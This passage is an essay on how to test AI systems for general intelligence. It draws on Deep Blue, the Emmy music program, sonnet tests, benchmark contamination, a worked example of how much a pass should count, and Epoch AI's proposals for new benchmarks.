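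Hofstadter gave up chess as a marker of intelligence in February 1996, after Deep Blue's first match against Garry Kasparov. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times. He now believed a machine could play without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. A year later McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite, that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly. Both men accepted that there was more than one way to play well, but they disagreed about whether "thinking" should describe the result or the method.

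Many critics called Deep Blue unintelligent because it searched blindly through millions of positions. McDermott thought this a bad reason, arguing that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that aren't themselves intelligent. A grandmaster's insight might come from unconsciously comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. A computer that did the same would look as blind as Deep Blue, because people could watch it check each one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, adds that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain chooses a move, so nobody can say that its methods are entirely unlike a computer's.

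McDermott's own reason was that Deep Blue was so narrow. This is a better objection to calling it generally intelligent, and people can check it without a theory of the mind. The argument about method continues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), where the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do. Even if she is right, a system could still be general if it did a wide range of things well by inhuman methods.

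Kasparov himself read too much into Deep Blue's play. When it refused a move that would have brought it a quick advantage, he thought it was "showing a very human sense of danger", according to Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*. He understood chess as well as anyone alive, but he couldn't tell from the moves alone whether they came from a humanlike mind.

### Chopin by computer

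Hofstadter had similar expectations of music. According to UC Santa Cruz (1996), he had speculated that a program would need full human intelligence, and even consciousness, to compose deep and original music. In his 1979 book, he scorned the idea that a mass-produced twenty-dollar "music box" might soon produce pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written.

In the spring of 1995, Hofstadter came across a mazurka that Emmy had written in Chopin's style. He knew the real mazurkas well, and he played this one several times with growing confusion because it seemed to express something. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he says he might not have accepted it as a lost work by Chopin, but he would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it.

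Emmy's basic method is to chop up a composer's pieces and reassemble the fragments. Hofstadter, in *Sounds Like Bach*, compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece has to fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture. Each voice has to move from note to note much as it does in the originals, and each fragment has to occupy a position in the new piece similar to the one it had in the original. Cope added many finer mechanisms, but Emmy had never heard a note or felt anything.

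Hofstadter tried Emmy's music on audiences. When he played them short pieces by Bach and by Emmy, about two thirds usually picked out the real Bach. At that rate Emmy would fail a test that required listeners to do no better than guessing, but would narrowly pass by Turing's figure of 70 per cent. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory faculty took Emmy's mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for the computer's. At the University of Oregon the audience heard one piece by Bach, one by Emmy and one by Steve Larson, a human composer. They took Emmy's piece for Bach's. They also took Larson's for the computer's, which dismayed him, according to *Music*, a news report from 1997. If they assumed one piece per composer, they must have taken Bach's piece for Larson's.

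These tests were informal and used very few pieces, so they don't show how often Emmy would fool musicians in general. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a task requires general intelligence, and Emmy, which could only recombine scores, wrote music that experts took for a master's.

Hofstadter gloomily concluded that Chopin, music or the human mind might be shallower than he had thought. A less gloomy possibility is that, because Emmy worked from Chopin's own mazurkas, its output kept some of their expressiveness. A phrase written with feeling may still sound expressive when a program moves it somewhere else. Listeners might then have correctly heard emotion in the music and been wrong only about its source. The same could be true of any system that learns from human art, including a language model.

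### Do critics keep moving the target?

People who are impressed by AI often complain that critics drop each test as soon as a machine passes it. Dennett mocks the habit by having an imaginary objector call chess trivial compared with art, "now that the World Chess Champion is a computer". The complaint is easy to make against Hofstadter, who in the 1996 interview ranked chess below music and literature because chess lacks deep emotional qualities such as resignation and joy. By then Emmy's mazurka had already shaken him. In the same story the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or a tax return that didn't lead to an audit.

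Critics reply that a pass can expose a weakness in the test. A doctor is right to stop relying on a blood test that comes back positive for healthy patients. Deep Blue played championship chess but plainly lacked general intelligence, so people had to give up the belief that playing at that level required it.

This reply works only if the doctor has some other way of knowing that the patients are healthy. Critics of Deep Blue had other evidence, because they could point to all the things it couldn't do besides play chess. A critic who rejects a test only because a machine passed it is assuming that machines can't be intelligent, and no test could change their mind. Critics who have misjudged one marker of intelligence should also be less confident about the next one they propose. Hofstadter did become less confident, and after thinking about Emmy for several years, he wrote that he still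 had no clear resolution.

Optimists revise their tests too. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI says that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer specialist science questions, like those in the GPQA benchmark, to affect the economy much more than it did when models got half of them right. His colleague Greg Burnham thinks that, on the whole, the feats people expected to signal general AI haven't been badly chosen. He counts chess as a failure but Winograd schemas as a partial success, because solving them came with a real new ability to use language flexibly. Adamczewski doubts that AI would have had much impact if progress had stopped there.

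The argument is partly about definitions. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the meaning of artificial general intelligence has shifted since only technical papers used the term. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several definitions and finds that whether a system qualifies depends largely on which one is used. Some performance-based definitions are so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. Chollet's definition, which treats intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, risks being too narrow if people apply it only through his puzzles, because they may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. Two people can therefore accept the same result and disagree about whether it is a pass.

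### How much a pass should count

A pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by the chance that a general system would pass, divided by the chance that a narrow one would. Suppose that a general system passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time and a narrow one 5 per cent. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented for illustration. A pass then multiplies the odds by

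90 ÷ 5 = 18

Now suppose that developers spend a year building systems for this particular test, and that 60 per cent of those narrow systems pass. The same result now multiplies the odds by only

90 ÷ 60 = 1.5

The table shows what this does to someone who starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is general.

| Chance that a narrow system passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | Probability after a pass | A failure divides the odds by |
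|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 67% | 9.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 4 |

After specialists have spent a year learning to beat a test, a pass is little evidence that a system has general intelligence. The test can remain useful long afterward, though, because a failure should still count as evidence that a system lacks it.

The same arithmetic helps with the dispute about moving targets. In 1957 people could reasonably think that a narrow program had very little chance of becoming chess champion. Deep Blue showed how one could do it, so they had to raise their estimate, and a chess victory became much weaker evidence of general intelligence. Raising the estimate is justified when a critic has seen how a narrow system did the task. But a critic who raises it to 90 per cent every time a machine passes a test, without looking at how, will always divide 90 by 90 and so count every pass as no evidence.

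Repeating a test makes a lucky pass less likely, but a narrow system can also pass without luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that Turing never specified how much a given level of success should raise anyone's confidence. That depends on the length and number of sessions and the skill of the questioners. With enough long sessions and expert questioners, the chance that an unintelligent machine passes by luck becomes as small as anyone likes. But Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov by luck, and a hundred more matches would have shown only that it was very good at chess.

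### The case of the sonnet

A machine's success with sonnets is more impressive because the programs built specially to write them never convinced Dartmouth's judges. ChatGPT 3.5, which passed with lay readers, was a general-purpose model that could also draft a letter or write computer code. Its makers hadn't designed it to win a poetry contest, so the high pass rate for targeted systems is the wrong figure to divide by when weighing its success.

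But training can prepare a model for a test without anyone intending it, because the training text already contains many poems and much commentary on them. This problem is easier to measure with exam questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Researchers hid one of the answer options, and GPT-4 guessed the missing option correctly 57 per cent of the time. Knowing the subject is little help in guessing how an examiner worded an option, so the model may well have seen the questions in training.

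A model doesn't need to have seen the exact assignment to write a passable poem. Emmy produced fairly convincing music by recombining a few dozen pieces by one composer, and a language model has far more to draw on. The figure to divide by is therefore the chance that a system would satisfy lay readers if it had absorbed a huge amount of verse but could do little that was new to it.

That chance is probably high. Models of the generation that passed with readers of poetry solved hardly any of Chollet's original puzzles, which ordinary people find easy, so those readers weren't responding to a general ability to learn. Today's models do well at both, but the evidence that they are more general comes from the puzzles, the proofs and the software, and their poems add little to it.

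Expert judges are harder to convince than lay readers. In the largest experiment with trained writers as judges, they preferred the machine's prose only after researchers had fine-tuned a model on one author's books. General-purpose models have passed with lay readers, but the systems that passed with experts were specialized. A general-purpose model that won over experts from a prompt alone would be better evidence of general intelligence than either result.

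Asking the machine about its poem would also help show whether it has general intelligence. In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson objected that winning Turing's game is only one of the many things an intelligent being can do. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a long conversation draws on memory, arithmetic, the rules of games, politics and whatever else the interrogator thinks of, so a machine would need many abilities to do very well at it. This is a good defence of conversation as a test, but it doesn't apply to a sonnet judged on its own, because the judge can't ask follow-up questions.

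A conversation is also a better test than a sonnet because it is harder to pass with stored replies. McDermott later calculated that a machine relying on them would need a table with about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries to get through fifty exchanges, far more than the observable universe could hold, while a machine that plays back a single sonnet needs one entry. His calculation rules out a complete table of replies, but it doesn't rule out every other shortcut.

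### What would make a test more informative

A better test would be one narrow systems rarely pass, even when their makers try hard. Keeping the task secret helps, because Goodhart's law applies to any published target and nobody can tune a system for a task they don't know about. Burnham recommends keeping a benchmark fairly secret and not too famous. His team built one from chess puzzles, reasoning that a model that can solve very hard mathematics should be able to work through a chess puzzle even if its makers have never cared about chess. He also mentions waiting for the latest popular video game and seeing whether a model can play it.

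Adamczewski objects that a new video game might show only that a model generalises to video games. An employer might learn very little from it about how the model would do as an office temp. So breadth matters too. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a "narrow and general dilemma", in which AI systems beat people on particular tasks but can't match the range of problems that people solve. It concludes that testers need a wide variety of problems, since similar benchmarks can share the same weakness.

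A system built for one test might pass it 60 per cent of the time but have only a 5 per cent chance on an unrelated task that its makers didn't expect. On the same invented figures, passing both would multiply the odds that the system is general by 1.5 × 18 = 27, and nearly all of that increase comes from the unexpected task. Burnham suggests keeping two very different hidden benchmarks, one of dull office work and one of games, and checking whether models improve on both at the same time. He acknowledges that a company might happen to buy training exercises that closely resemble one of the hidden tests, and that the testers might never find out.

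Testers should also publish how many attempts and how much human help a pass took, because picking the best of many drafts can make a model seem better than it is. One recent alternative to the Turing test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Damassino, bases part of the score on how many questions a machine needs to complete an enquiry.

Unsolved problems are useful tests because they have no existing answer to leak. A system that solves one may still be narrow, as the Argonne program was when it proved its theorem in 1996. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of generality because Claude is a general-purpose model, but Levent Alpöge also worked on the proof, so the result reflects their combined ability. Within a week, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000.

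### Epoch AI's proposals

Models had become too good for the usual reasoning benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) sets out a plan for new ones. The usual tasks use only text, are easy for a computer to grade, can be done by human experts, and take those experts at most several hours. The post recommends giving up at least one of four features, which would take more time and money.

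- Text only. The Epoch team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40 per cent right. People seem to need well under half an hour for the whole task.
- Short tasks. Models could play a long run of games such as *Magic: The Gathering*, a strategic card game, to show whether they improve with experience as people do. They could also take on very large software projects, such as a compiler as efficient as the ones programmers commonly use.
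- Easy grading. Human professionals could judge work that has no single right answer, such as an article analysing a set of data.
- Human experts as the ceiling. Models could attempt problems that nobody has solved, or try to beat the best known result on a task with no maximum score, such as making a numerical program run faster.

Some of these ideas have dated quickly. Epoch AI counted ARC-AGI and other video game tests among the benchmarks that go beyond text, and four months later GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's own memory settings, had nearly completed the third ARC test. The furniture puzzle may not last much longer, but it is useful because one person can invent a test like it in a week, so testers can keep producing tasks that no developer has prepared for. Open mathematical problems have lasted better as a type of test. A problem stops being a test once it is solved, but there are plenty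 of others, and each solution is valuable in itself.

The post also considers trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Some models advise walking, which leaves the car at home. Epoch AI compares such mistakes to human cognitive biases and expects them to matter little in practice. People also fall for trick questions, so one silly answer is weak evidence that a system isn't general, though it does count against claims that AI never errs.

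Epoch AI proposes that models submit work that a computer can't grade to venues where people already judge one another's work. A model could try to win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. The precedent is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Google submitted its solutions anonymously, according to Burnham, and the judges used a marking process that the Olympiad had refined over decades.

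Short-story prizes would be harder to adapt. Olympiad judges use detailed rubrics and settle on a score through discussion, while the judges of a story contest may disagree because their tastes differ. Burnham also worries that machine-written entries would flood editors. A contest could avoid that by agreeing in advance to take one story from each model. The developers would have to submit it unedited, say how many others the model had written, and disclose whether they had trained the model for the contest. If a general-purpose model then won on its only attempt, its developers could enter the same model for the law review and the conference prize to test its range as well as its prose.
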